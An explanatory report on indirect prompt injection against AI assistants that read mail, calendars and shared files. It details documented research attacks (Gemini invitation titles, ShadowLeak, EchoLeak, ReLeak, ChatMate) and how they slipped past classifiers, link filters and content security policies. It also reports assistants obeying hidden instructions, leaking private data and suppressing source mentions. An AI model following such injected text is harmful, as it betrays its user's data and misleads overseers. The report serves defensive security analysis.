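# Permission models for AI assistants that read untrusted mail, calendar entries and files

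## What does an assistant read when it opens a mailbox, a calendar or a file?

An AI assistant for office work is a large language model connected to tools that read and act on a person's mail, calendar and files. The model itself takes in and produces text. To search mail or add a calendar entry, it writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call, and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result.

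Google's office suite has had a connection of this kind in public developer preview since 1 May 2026, according to Google's *New* (2026), a notice to developers. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting AI applications to outside services. Google's setup guide for mail, *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, covers Anthropic's Claude as well as Google's own Antigravity, so the model that reads a Gmail account need not come from Google.

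Other people write most of the mail in a mailbox, and anyone who knows the address can add to it. Untrusted content is anything in the assistant's input that someone other than the user or the operator (the company that runs the assistant) could have written. An assistant that reads mail cannot avoid untrusted content, and it acts with its user's rights. It therefore needs a permission model, which is a set of rules on which actions it may take, on which data, at whose request and under which conditions.

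### From a request to an action

When a user types "summarise today's mail", the model's input already contains the operator's standing instructions and a prose description of each tool. For example, the entry for fetching a single message in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* explains when to use that tool and gives sample user requests. The model processes the user's sentence together with all of this text.

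The assistant's first output is a tool call. In Google's format, this is a short record with the name of the tool, here `search_threads`, and its arguments, here a filter for today's date. The software runs the search in the user's account and gets back a list of conversations. According to the *MCP Tools Reference*, each message in the list comes by default with its sender, recipients, subject and a snippet of its body. Text written by strangers therefore enters the model's input before the assistant opens any message.

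A proper summary requires more content, so the model outputs a second call, `get_thread`, which returns the full content of a conversation's messages unless the caller asks for less. The software adds that content to the input and runs the model again. The model may now produce the summary or another tool call. If the user had also asked for a reply, the next call might be `create_draft`, which leaves a draft in the mailbox for the user to review and send.

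The technique is simple. The software developer Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, described code that scans the model's output for a request, runs it and puts the result into the next prompt; his own version took a few dozen lines of Python. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a proposed defence for such systems, write the same loop as a formula. At step $t$ the model receives

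$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, the $A$ terms are the model's earlier outputs and the $O$ terms are everything the tools have returned. The model produces its next action $A_t$ from $H_t$ as a whole. The loop stops when an output contains no tool call.

In the formula, a stranger's message is part of $O$, so it is among the causes of every later action, including unrelated ones. The message also stays in $O$. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), another proposed defence, singles out the case in which hostile text enters during an early read, sits in the history for several steps and influences an action only when the assistant is about to change something, so a check on the step right after the read would miss it.

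The software that assembles the input records which piece came from the user and which from a tool. Zhang and colleagues' defence uses this record to replace the fetched piece, leave the user's piece alone and check whether the proposed action changes. The model, however, receives the pieces joined into one sequence of text. Developers can put markers around fetched material and train the model to follow them, but the markers are part of the same sequence, and following them is only a learned tendency. No mechanism inside the model stops a sentence in an email from working as an instruction. As He and colleagues put it, models "cannot yet perfectly distinguish between instructions and data".

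Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in content the assistant will read, in order to change what the assistant does. In Willison's example, a message addresses the assistant by name and tells it to delete the user's mail, and the assistant reads that message while summarising the inbox. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the assistant. Researchers have made it work against commercial products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot.

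Security engineers have long called this pattern the confused deputy problem, in which a party with fewer rights tricks a program into misusing its greater rights. The stranger cannot read the user's files but the assistant can, so the stranger tries to use the assistant's access. Ordinary access control therefore helps little. Google's mail server gives the assistant the same permissions as the user, which Google presents as a safety feature. This does keep the assistant out of other people's accounts. But when injected text makes the assistant fetch the user's private correspondence, the access check correctly allows the request, because the user is permitted to read those messages.

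### Inside a message, an invitation and a file

An email consists of an envelope and contents. Mail servers use the envelope for delivery. According to *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), a draft revision of the delivery standard, the envelope holds an originator address, to which error reports go, and one or more recipient addresses. The recipient's mail program displays the contents, and the assistant mostly works from them.

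An email begins with header fields, each made up of a name, a colon and a value. The standard, *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), requires only two, the date and the author's address in "From". An optional "Reply-To" field gives the address where the author suggests sending replies. The sender's side fills in all of these, so the presence of a value is no evidence that it is true.

The "Subject" field is free text and can contain several paragraphs. Resnick limits a single line to 998 characters, but a field may continue over many lines, and it has no maximum length once software joins them. A mail program would show only the first few words in the inbox, but a model may receive the whole subject.

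The body of a message follows the header fields. In the basic standard, it consists of plain lines of text. A companion set of standards called MIME adds formatting and attachments by dividing the body into parts. According to Google's *REST Resource*, Gmail passes a message to other software as a tree of these parts. Each part has a content type and its own header fields, and attachments also have a file name.

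A user and an assistant can read different text in the same email. Many emails contain the message twice, as plain text and as HTML, the markup language of web pages, but the format doesn't require the two versions to match. HTML can also contain text that is invisible on screen, such as white letters on a white background. The connector determines which version the model receives. One third-party Gmail tool, described in Glama's *get_thread*, omits the HTML by default because it can be excessively large.

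The usual division between a message and its metadata (the data about an item, as distinct from its body) is less useful than it looks, because the sender writes some of the metadata. The sender composes the subject and names the attachments, and Gmail automatically generates the snippet from the sender's words. The narrowest format for fetching a conversation in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* keeps message identifiers, labels, a timestamp and a size estimate, and drops the subject and the snippet. That is a sensible limit, though an assistant restricted to those fields could report little more than how many messages had arrived.

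A calendar invitation is less structured than it looks in a calendar program. It names an organiser and the people invited. The iCalendar standard, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), also provides for a summary (which calendar programs show as the title), a description, a location, comments and attachments. The location field accepts any text, not just the name of a place.

The description field has the most room for text in a calendar entry, and ordinary organisers use it to tell people what to do. The IETF's *Event Publishing Extensions to iCalendar* notes that people commonly put links there to further information about an event. A legitimate invitation may tell the reader to join by a certain link, read a document beforehand and confirm by Tuesday. A filter that looked for commands would therefore flag many legitimate entries, and an attacker can word malicious instructions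 the same way.

Shared files pose a different problem because one file can contain text from several people. A file has a name, an owner, text and often comments. The owner is one account, but anyone with editing rights may have written a given paragraph, and anyone with commenting rights may have written the comments. A trusted colleague may also have pasted in a passage from a customer's email. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat shared documents as untrusted even when a legitimate tool returns them, along with emails, web pages, database records and stored notes that come from outside. This label is imprecise because it also covers the colleague's own sentences, but the assistant has no way to separate those from the pasted passage when a tool returns the file as one block of text.

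### Information and authority

Knowing whether a piece of text is true does not settle whether its author has authority, meaning the right to tell the assistant what to do. The two questions are easy to confuse.

If a dental practice writes to say that Thursday's appointment has moved to Friday, and the message is genuine and accurate, the assistant should report it. But the practice has no right to cancel the user's Friday lunch. Conversely, a user who asks for a table on a day when the restaurant is closed is wrong about the facts but still has full authority. An assistant that trusted text in proportion to its accuracy would get both cases wrong.

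He and colleagues build their defence on this distinction. They argue that in legitimate work the user's instruction drives the action, while fetched content supplies evidence and details. In their example, a user asks the assistant to read a web page and write to Alice if it is in English, otherwise to Bob. The page properly affects who gets the message, but if the message goes to Carol instead, the page has had an effect the user never allowed.

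Content is harder to separate from instructions when users delegate. Willison imagines asking an assistant to update a to-do list with the action items from Julia's latest email. The user wants Julia's words to determine only what goes on the list, so a request in her email to delete last month's list would exceed the user's permission.

In the extreme case, a user tells the assistant to complete the to-do list in a file that strangers can edit. The defence by He and colleagues excludes this case because an attacker can simply add an item to the list, without any trickery. The exclusion is fair, since a method that traces actions back to the user's request cannot rule out the added item when the request was to do whatever the file contains. But people will make such requests, and only a limit on the actions available to the assistant, whatever the reason for the action, protects them then.

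They also leave out attacks that affect only the text the assistant writes, such as a stranger's message that makes it write a misleading summary but leads to no tool call. A false invoice that the assistant summarises faithfully is an older problem, because it would have deceived a person reading the mail without an assistant.

### What the attacker has, and how tests keep score

The basic threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker can do, gives the attacker few capabilities. The attacker knows the victim's address and can send an item to it, but has no password, cannot see the conversation between the user and the assistant, and has no access to the model or its settings. Zhang and colleagues add that the attacker does not control the user's request, the operator's instructions or the tool definitions. They exclude malicious users and compromised software, which are real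 dangers but have other remedies.

Google advises against having an assistant process email from unverified sources. Anyone who asks for a summary of the day's mail goes against this advice unless they first remove such email by hand.

The attacker's knowledge of the assistant is less certain. He and colleagues test two kinds of attacker. Their "realistic" attacker knows nothing about the system, its defences or the user's current task, and must write text that works across many of them. Their adaptive attacker knows all of it, observes how the defence responds and revises the text by automated search. They consider the second unlikely outside a laboratory. Attackers targeting a publicly sold product probably fall between the two, because they can subscribe to the same assistant and test their text on their own mailbox.

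Some attacks need the assistant to use a tool that the user's task doesn't require, as when a request for a summary ends in a payment. Others only change the details of a call that the user did ask for, such as the text that the assistant publishes. Removing unneeded tools stops only the first kind.

Researchers score defences with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the assistant still completes with the defence in place. Neither means much alone, since an assistant that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but complete no legitimate tasks.

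The attack success rate depends heavily on the attacker, and also on how success is defined. He and colleagues report a rate of 0% for their own defence against fixed attack texts, and 6.6% against an adaptive attacker when the assistant ran on Google's Gemini 2.5. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the harmful action takes effect. If an assistant proposes to forward a private file and is then blocked, they score the attack as a failure. They observed no successful attacks in their main tests. The assistant completed an average of 76.1% of its users' tasks while under attack.

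## What have attackers achieved with a message or an invitation?

In tests, security researchers have used single emails and calendar invitations to make commercial assistants leak private mail, delete appointments and open the windows of a flat. The companies have since fixed the flaws. There is far less evidence that criminals have done the same.

Depending on the case, the attacker needs the assistant to take an extra action, change a value in an action the user requested, or only include certain words in its answer. Most of the attacks require an extra action, such as opening a web address that the user never mentioned.

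### Taking control of Gemini through meeting titles

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, ran the widest set of tests. They attacked Google's Gemini through its web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They assumed an attacker who knows the victim's email address, owns a laptop and has no expertise in attacking AI models.

Most of the attacks used a meeting invitation with instructions to Gemini in its title. The attackers also put instructions in the subject line of an email, once to start a video call and once to leak mail. The victim did not have to open anything, because the assistant fetches lists that include titles and subjects.

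A Google Calendar setting controls whether a stranger's invitation reaches the calendar. Invitations can be added from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Nassi and colleagues expect that most people have not changed this setting, and note that a boss, a spouse or a former friend would count as a known sender.

The user triggered the attack by asking an ordinary question, such as what meetings they had that week. Google had a safeguard at this point. Gemini consisted of a central model that planned the work and separate agents for the calendar, mail, home appliances and so on. Only the central model could start an agent, and it received only the agent's output. But the calendar agent's output included the meeting titles, because the user had asked for them, so the attacker's text reached the central model anyway. In many of the attacks, the text also delayed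 the harmful action until the user's next routine reply, such as a thank-you. The central model then started the agent for the home or the phone. Zhang and colleagues designed their defence for delays of this kind.

The researchers sort 14 scenarios into five classes. In short-term context poisoning, the attacker's text affects a single conversation. In long-term memory poisoning, it enters the information Gemini keeps between conversations. In tool misuse, the agent that read the text also carries out the harmful action. In automatic agent invocation, a different agent carries it out. In automatic app invocation, Gemini launches another app on an Android phone, such as the browser or Zoom, and the attacker can also use that app's permissions.

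| Class | Scenario | Initial risk | Estimated risk with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive content | High | Low |
| | Spam | Medium | Very low |
| | Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Low | Very low |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows | Critical | Medium |
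| | Turning on the boiler | High | Low |
| | Switching lights | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| | Locating the user | High | Low |
| | Streaming video of the user | Critical | Medium |
| | Leaking meetings | Very high | Medium |
| | Leaking emails | Critical | Medium |
| | A worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |

Three of these scenarios go further than the paper's experiments. The phishing scenario extends the spam test, in which Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project and supplied the link. The disinformation scenario relies on someone else's earlier demonstration. The worm, an email that would collect the victim's contacts and send itself to them, is extrapolated from the email leak. One test leaked only the titles of six meetings and another only the subject of one email, but these leaks show that an attacker can extract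 data this way.

### How far the risk falls with safeguards

The risk ratings combine impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of four scores, for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and user involvement. Higher likelihood scores mean an easier attack. Nearly every attack was rated "very likely", since a laptop, an address and a routine question were enough. The initial ratings therefore differ almost entirely because of impact.

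Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but in their list, 10 of the 14 scenarios (71%) are at that level. The 73% figure matches 11 out of 15, probably because they counted the video attack twice in their summary, once for the calendar and once for email. The difference is small and does not affect the argument.

The lower ratings in the last column deserve more caution. They assume an assistant with five safeguards:

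- isolation between agents
- limits on starting one tool or agent after another
- fixed checks on inputs and outputs
- user confirmation for operations that involve outside data
- a comparison of what the assistant would do with and without that data.

The researchers did not build such an assistant and attack it. They estimated that an attacker would now need AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and several months. In their scoring, the likelihood becomes

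$$\frac{1+1+3+0+0+2}{6} \approx 1.17$$

which they class as "unlikely". That class ends at 1.2. If any one of the six scores were a point higher, for instance because the attacker needed three weeks instead of several months, the average would be 1.33 and the attack would be "moderately likely". By their own matrix, all six threats now at medium would then return to high. Their claim that safeguards help is plausible, but the estimate is too fragile to show how much.

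The team reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google responded with more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that look for injected instructions, and it tested these measures internally. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live product.

### A leak that stayed inside the calendar

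In January 2026, about half a year after Google's statement, the security company Miggo disclosed another attack on Gemini that began with an invitation. This time the attacker's text was in the event's description, The Hacker News reported. It had no effect until the user asked an innocent question, such as whether there were any meetings on Tuesday.

Gemini then summarised the user's private meetings for a day, created a new calendar event and wrote the summary into its description. The user saw a harmless answer. Many companies' calendar configurations let the attacker see the new event and read the summary. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it.

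The attack required Gemini to take an extra action, but only one it is designed to perform: creating an event in the user's own calendar. A link filter would not have stopped the leak, because no data went to an unfamiliar web address. The data leaked because the calendar's sharing settings let other people see the event. Any attempt to close an assistant's outbound channels therefore has to cover shared calendars.

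### A request from the provider's own servers

In ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, the model spends five to 30 minutes searching sources and then writes a report. Users can connect Deep Research to Gmail. In *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware describes how it used one email to extract personal data from a connected mailbox.

The email looked like routine correspondence about a company restructuring, and HTML formatting could hide its instructions from a human reader. The mailbox also held a genuine message with an employee's name and address. When the user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee process, Deep Research read both messages. It then opened a URL on the attacker's server that contained the employee's details. It did not ask the user to confirm the request or display anything about it.

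Radware needed several attempts before the attack worked. The model refused direct requests to send personal data. When the researchers changed the wording, it looked up the suspicious address in a search engine instead of opening it. The version that worked presented the attacker's server as a company system and had the model encode the personal details first, so the software that makes web requests received a string with no recognisable name or address. Radware, which sells protection for AI agents, reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but does not say how many it ran. The figure supports the claim that the attack was reliable, but it cannot be used to compare products.

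Where the request came from matters more than the success rate. It left from OpenAI's servers, so it could not be inspected by the controls companies place on traffic leaving their own network and laptops. The attacker could also choose where the request went. Radware found no limit on the addresses Deep Research could open comparable to the one on an assistant's web page, which can usually load images only from approved sites.

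Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and acknowledged it on 3 September. The tests covered only Gmail, though Radware argues that an attacker could use calendars and file stores equally well.

### EchoLeak, where the answer carried the data

Some of the attacks on Gemini only changed what the assistant said. In one test, Google Assistant read out an abusive message when the user asked about meetings. Such attacks can be serious, although He and colleagues leave them out of their defence. In EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked confidential data simply by writing an answer, without sending a message or running code for the attacker.

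*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack for Aim Labs, the research group that discovered it. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. The attacker sends an employee one email, which can come from any outside address. Copilot searches mail, files and chats for material relevant to each question, so the attacker has to make it likely that a search will return this email. Aim Labs did this by covering many common office topics in one long message.

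The attack took effect when the employee asked Copilot about one of these topics. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Following the attacker's text, it put the most sensitive information it had into the web address of an image and included the image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information out. Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on a link, though they did have to use Copilot.

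Four safeguards stood in the way:

1. **The injection classifier.** Microsoft used a classifier to keep injected instructions away from the model. Aim Labs phrased the text as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an assistant. Ordinary mail is full of such requests, and Ravia notes that good training data for these classifiers is scarce.
2. **Link removal.** Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. The filter covered the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a plain-text formatting language, but Markdown has other ways of writing the same link. The filter missed those, for links and for images.
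3. **The content security policy.** This is a list of sites from which a web page may load content, and the browser enforces it. The list excluded the attacker's server but included Microsoft's own services. One of them, part of Teams, would fetch any address that a request specified. The browser contacted only this approved service, which passed the request on to the attacker.
4. **Source mentions.** Copilot normally names the material behind an answer, which could have alerted the employee to a strange email. The attacker's text asked the reader not to refer to the email, for compliance reasons, and Copilot complied.

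In *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, Reddy and Gujral (2025) count the bypasses slightly differently. Their four include automatic image loading but not the source mentions. Loading images is normal browser behaviour, though, so it is better described as the route of the leak than as a failed safeguard.

The link filter and the list of approved sites failed because of ordinary software mistakes, which Microsoft could correct. The classifier and the source mentions are harder to repair because both depended on how a model processed a polite, plausible sentence, and an attacker can word such a sentence in endless ways.

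Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind on a major AI product, while Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions are fair, because the earlier attacks Willison mentions needed the user to click on a link and EchoLeak removed that step. He argues that such a leak is possible whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

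### Copilot after the repair

In June, Okemwa (2026) reported another Copilot leak in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*. The flaw exposed company files and authentication codes. The "attackers" in the title were security researchers.

In December, the team behind EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks under the name ReLeak (Antipov, 2026, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*). According to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), the attacks start as before, with a malicious email that lies unread in the inbox until the user makes a legitimate request and Copilot retrieves it. The team then found three ways to get data out, which Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* describes in some detail.

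One of them closely resembled EchoLeak. Copilot put the data into the address of an image, and the browser's request reached the attacker through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing was already on the list of approved sites that Ravia had published in 2025.

Data also leaked through Microsoft's file storage. Copilot saved a file containing a link with the data in it, and a background process at Microsoft later fetched the link. In the tests, the user never opened the file, and the requests arrived one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, so someone watching only the conversation would have missed the leak.

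Copilot also ran code that sent the data straight to the attacker's server, although Microsoft stated in its documentation that the environment for running code blocked outgoing traffic.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft released fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. The researchers knew of no attacker who had used the flaws. Microsoft has now closed several routes by which data could leave, one at a time, but outside email still reaches the model and other routes probably remain.

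### Assistants that run code

An assistant that can run code gives the attacker more options, as in two other cases from 2026. In one, Salt Labs, a group of security researchers, tested the AI agent Manus with a connected Gmail account. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Manus recognised their first hidden instructions as malicious and warned the user. The researchers then disguised a short piece of code in an unusual encoding. While trying to decode the email, Manus ran the code on its server and gave a warning only afterwards. The code was harmless, so the test showed that an email could start a program but not what a criminal could have stolen. Manus has since received a patch.

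The other attack, ChatMate, started with a document instead of a message. According to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, the security company Rubrik presented it in Tokyo on 18 November 2026. When a user uploads a normal-looking document to Copilot, hidden instructions make Copilot exploit a flaw in the software that isolates its code from the rest of Microsoft's cloud. This gives the attacker a two-way connection to the victim's Copilot, through which they can type requests, such as a request for every document that contains a password. The victim sees only a harmless answer about the uploaded document.

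Copilot's code environment had no internet access, but the machine underneath it did. Rubrik reported the flaw, CVE-2026-32193, in February 2026. Microsoft fixed it in April and paid a $48,000 reward. The victim has to upload a document, which is more than an email attack requires, but uploading a document that someone else has sent is not unusual.

### What criminals have done

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, but on 7 October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign in which each message contained text for the human recipient and hidden text for an AI assistant. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the sample looked like internal correspondence. Its "From" and "To" fields held the same address, and it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge senders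 by reputation.

The human recipient got a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message. Many security products can't inspect a file encrypted this way. If the recipient ignored the email, the hidden text could make an assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in a summary of the inbox. The attacker needed only a false answer from the assistant, because the user would then open the attachment. Nassi and colleagues had anticipated this, arguing that people are more likely to trust a link from Google's assistant than the same link in an email.

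Barracuda sells protection against such attacks, and it gave no figure for the extent of the campaign. Mascellino describes what the hidden text could do but mentions no assistant that followed it. The campaign is good evidence that criminals are trying indirect prompt injection in email, but it does not establish that they have succeeded. Underhill (2026) had reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

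Two much larger campaigns used similar methods against other targets. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes one of them and relays Barracuda's count of phishing emails with hidden text. That text was harmless filler written to mislead spam filters, not to instruct an assistant, so citing the million as a count of prompt injections would be wrong.

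The other campaign used Google Calendar invitations to steal employees' Google accounts. Mondo's *Prevara koja kruži internetom* reports that it began in mid-August 2026 and that the security company Material Security blocked more than 68,000 malicious messages in one month. These invitations also targeted people rather than assistants. Many came from hijacked accounts at organisations the recipients already dealt with, so a calendar that accepts invitations only from known senders might well have accepted them. Criminals can already deliver invitations in bulk, but an attack on assistants would need different text.

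### The missing case of a changed value

There is no documented case of an assistant carrying out a user's request with one value altered by an attacker. The nearest is an example from Barracuda, in which an invoice email contained hidden text for the assistant that summarised it. The text was meant to add a false priority task to the summary, telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details. Mascellino lists this among real-world examples but reports no payment. Even in this example, the assistant would only have given a false summary, and an employee would have changed the account number.

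The absence of cases is weak evidence that the danger is small. Researchers have good reason to prefer demonstrations that nobody can mistake for normal behaviour, such as a window that opens by itself. If an assistant made a payment the user had requested, for the right amount but to the wrong account number, it would look like ordinary invoice fraud, and an investigator might never ask whether the assistant had supplied the number.

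## How does the problem differ from conventional mail security?

Companies have filtered incoming mail for decades, yet the emails behind EchoLeak and ShadowLeak reached the mailbox. Mail gateways inspect messages before delivery for disreputable senders, malicious software, dangerous links and signs of fraud, but an attacker can hijack an assistant with an email that has none of these.

### What a mail gateway looks for

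According to Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes*, the service first checks the sender's reputation, which rejects most spam. A malware scan then moves infected messages to quarantine, a holding area outside the mailbox. The service then applies any rules the company has written. Finally, content filters label messages as bulk mail, spam, phishing or spoofing (mail under a forged sender address). Messages that are almost certainly phishing always go to quarantine, but the company can choose to send other labelled messages to the Junk folder instead.

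Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's more advanced mail protection, adds further checks, according to Microsoft's step-by-step guide. It uses SPF, DKIM and DMARC to test whether the sender's domain authorised the message. It also looks for impersonation, such as a colleague's address with one letter replaced by a lookalike from another alphabet, and learns whom each user normally writes to.

Defender's antivirus engine compares attachments with known malware and identifies each file's real type, so renaming a program as a text file does not hide it. Because new malware is not yet in any catalogue, Defender then opens the attachments in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and monitors them for harmful behaviour. Machine-learning classifiers check the headers, wording and web addresses for signs of phishing.

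Link rewriting deals with websites that turn malicious after delivery. Defender replaces every web address in a message with one that leads to a Microsoft server. When the user clicks, the server checks the original address against current information before sending the user on. Defender can also remove a message from mailboxes if it recognises the threat only after delivery.

Microsoft's service commitments require its standard filters to stop more than 99% of spam, with fewer than one false positive in 250,000 messages. These are contractual targets, not test results, but they show how rarely a company expects its gateway to block legitimate mail.

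### What changes when an assistant reads the mail

The harmful part of a prompt injection can be ordinary prose. In tests by the security company Permiso, text added to an email, with no attachment, made Copilot's summary include a believable security alert. A sandbox has nothing to run in such a message. Link rewriting doesn't help much either. In the EchoLeak attack, the URL that carried the data was complete only once Copilot wrote it into an answer, and the browser loaded it without a click.

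A mail gateway mostly checks a message on arrival, but injected text takes effect when the assistant retrieves it, perhaps weeks later and in response to an unrelated question. A test at delivery cannot fully reproduce the conditions at retrieval, because the result depends on what the user will ask and which tools the assistant will have.

The delay before the assistant reads a message gives defenders some extra time to remove it. Microsoft says Defender can also flag an injection in a shared file during a Copilot conversation. Deleting a message after the assistant has read it may not be enough. Microsoft warns that hidden instructions can change an assistant's memory while it processes an email, and that change can remain after the email is deleted.

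A person who falls for a phishing email usually gives the attacker a password or runs a file, and the attacker then has to find the valuable data. An assistant can search the mailbox and send out the results while answering a single question.

Human suspicion also plays a smaller part when an assistant reads the mail. Microsoft (2026) lists urgency, curiosity and impersonation as ways phishing lowers a user's guard, and many recipients notice them. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) cites simulations in which about 9% to 20% of people fell for the phishing email. Suspicion is hard to improve, and Litvak also cites a study of 12,511 employees in which training did not significantly reduce clicks. But people differ, so a campaign sent to a whole company will probably reach someone who reports it, and gateways use such reports to find what they missed. If all the employees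 use the same assistant, an email that works on one mailbox may work on most of them, and nobody may read it closely enough to report it.

### What the user sees and what the model reads

Attackers already exploit the difference between what a mail program displays and what a model receives. In TechRepublic's *Are Your AI Assistants Under Attack?*, Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint describes recent attacks in which the HTML and plain-text versions of an email were completely different, so the unseen plain text could hold a prompt injection.

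An attacker can hide text within a single version of an email. ReversingLabs describes a test email in which the researchers set the instructions in white, with a font size and line height of zero.

A gateway can search for hidden text, but finding it proves little, because legitimate newsletters often hide a line that serves as the inbox preview. Criminals also hide harmless text to mislead filters. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* describes one phishing email with hidden passages from real Adidas newsletters and another with hidden text from a story on a fiction site. The senders apparently wanted an AI filter to mistake the emails for a well-known brand's newsletter or a piece of creative writing.

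Developers can narrow the gap by cleaning a message before the model reads it. A guide by FK Innovate recommends removing scripts, hidden metadata, styling and tracking pixels (tiny images that report when someone opens an email). The software then cuts the older messages quoted below the new one and passes only plain text to the model.

Styling can make text invisible, so a program that removes the styling but keeps all the words turns a hidden instruction into a normal sentence. The program should first work out what a person would see, discard the rest and only then remove the formatting. It should also take the text from the version of the message that the mail program displays. Cutting the quoted messages may remove information the user wants, such as what a customer agreed to earlier in the exchange.

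Cleaning hidden content out of an email does not remove instructions written in visible text. Aim Labs' EchoLeak email was worded throughout as if to its human recipient, so cleaning would have left its instructions in place. Cleaning does ensure that a user who checks the email can find the attack, but in a zero-click attack the user has no reason to check.

### EFAIL, a leak from before AI assistants

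Mail programs leaked private text through image addresses years before EchoLeak. *Efail* (Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on S/MIME and OpenPGP, the two main standards for end-to-end email encryption. The attacker has already obtained an encrypted message, for instance from a hacked server, but cannot decrypt it.

In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker placed the encrypted message between two pieces of HTML in a new email to the victim. The first piece began the address of an image on the attacker's server, and the second ended it. The victim's mail program decrypted the message, joined the three parts into one page and requested the image. The address now contained the decrypted message, so the attacker's server received it.

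The other version altered the encrypted text itself. S/MIME used an encryption mode that decrypts each block with the help of the encrypted block before it:

$$P_i = \mathrm{dec}_s(C_i) \oplus C_{i-1}$$

Here $P_i$ is a block of readable text, the $C$ terms are encrypted blocks, $s$ is the secret key and $\oplus$ compares two blocks bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. Suppose the attacker knows one readable block, which is easy because many encrypted emails begin with the same standard header. The attacker can then replace $C_{i-1}$ with

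$$X = C_{i-1} \oplus P_i \oplus P_c$$

and the block will decrypt to $P_c$, a text of the attacker's choice. The block before it becomes random characters, which the attacker has to make the mail program ignore. With enough such blocks, the attacker can build an image address around the private text without ever learning the key.

Poddebniak and colleagues found ways to get data out of 23 of 35 S/MIME email programs and 10 of 28 OpenPGP email programs, though their EFAIL website puts the S/MIME count at 25. Sender authentication did not help, because the attacker sent a new email from their own address.

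Poddebniak and colleagues note in a draft of the EFAIL paper that people had previously considered loading outside images only a threat to privacy, since it reveals when someone opens a message. EFAIL used it to steal the message itself. EchoLeak used the same route in 2025, and it worked for a similar reason: software had combined a stranger's text with private text and then made a web request based on the result.

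The attack is easier against an assistant, because the assistant finds the private text itself, while the EFAIL attacker needed a copy of the encrypted message. The flaw is also harder to fix. A mail program can display each part of an email separately, and a later draft of the S/MIME standard warns developers to treat the parts as coming from different origins. But an assistant often has to consider a stranger's message and private material together, for example to check a proposed meeting time against the user's calendar.

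The EFAIL team called the first fixes to mail programs "specific hotfixes", and researchers soon published ways to bypass those in Thunderbird and Apple Mail. Copilot has since had a similar series of leaks and fixes.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on websites that send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If the website pastes a visitor's entry directly into a command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it.

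Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer writes the command with a placeholder, and the website sends the visitor's entry separately. The database has already fixed the command's structure, so it treats the entry as a value, whatever the entry contains.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models do not separate commands from values as a database does. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. In his view, markers and training are attempts to add a distinction that the technology does not have. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

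Willison's description of the mechanism is right for current models, and he sensibly leaves open what future ones might do. But even a better model would not remove another obstacle. A website should never run a visitor's surname as a command, so its developer can draw the line between data and commands once, in advance. For an assistant, where that line falls depends on the user's request, as his example of Julia's action items showed.

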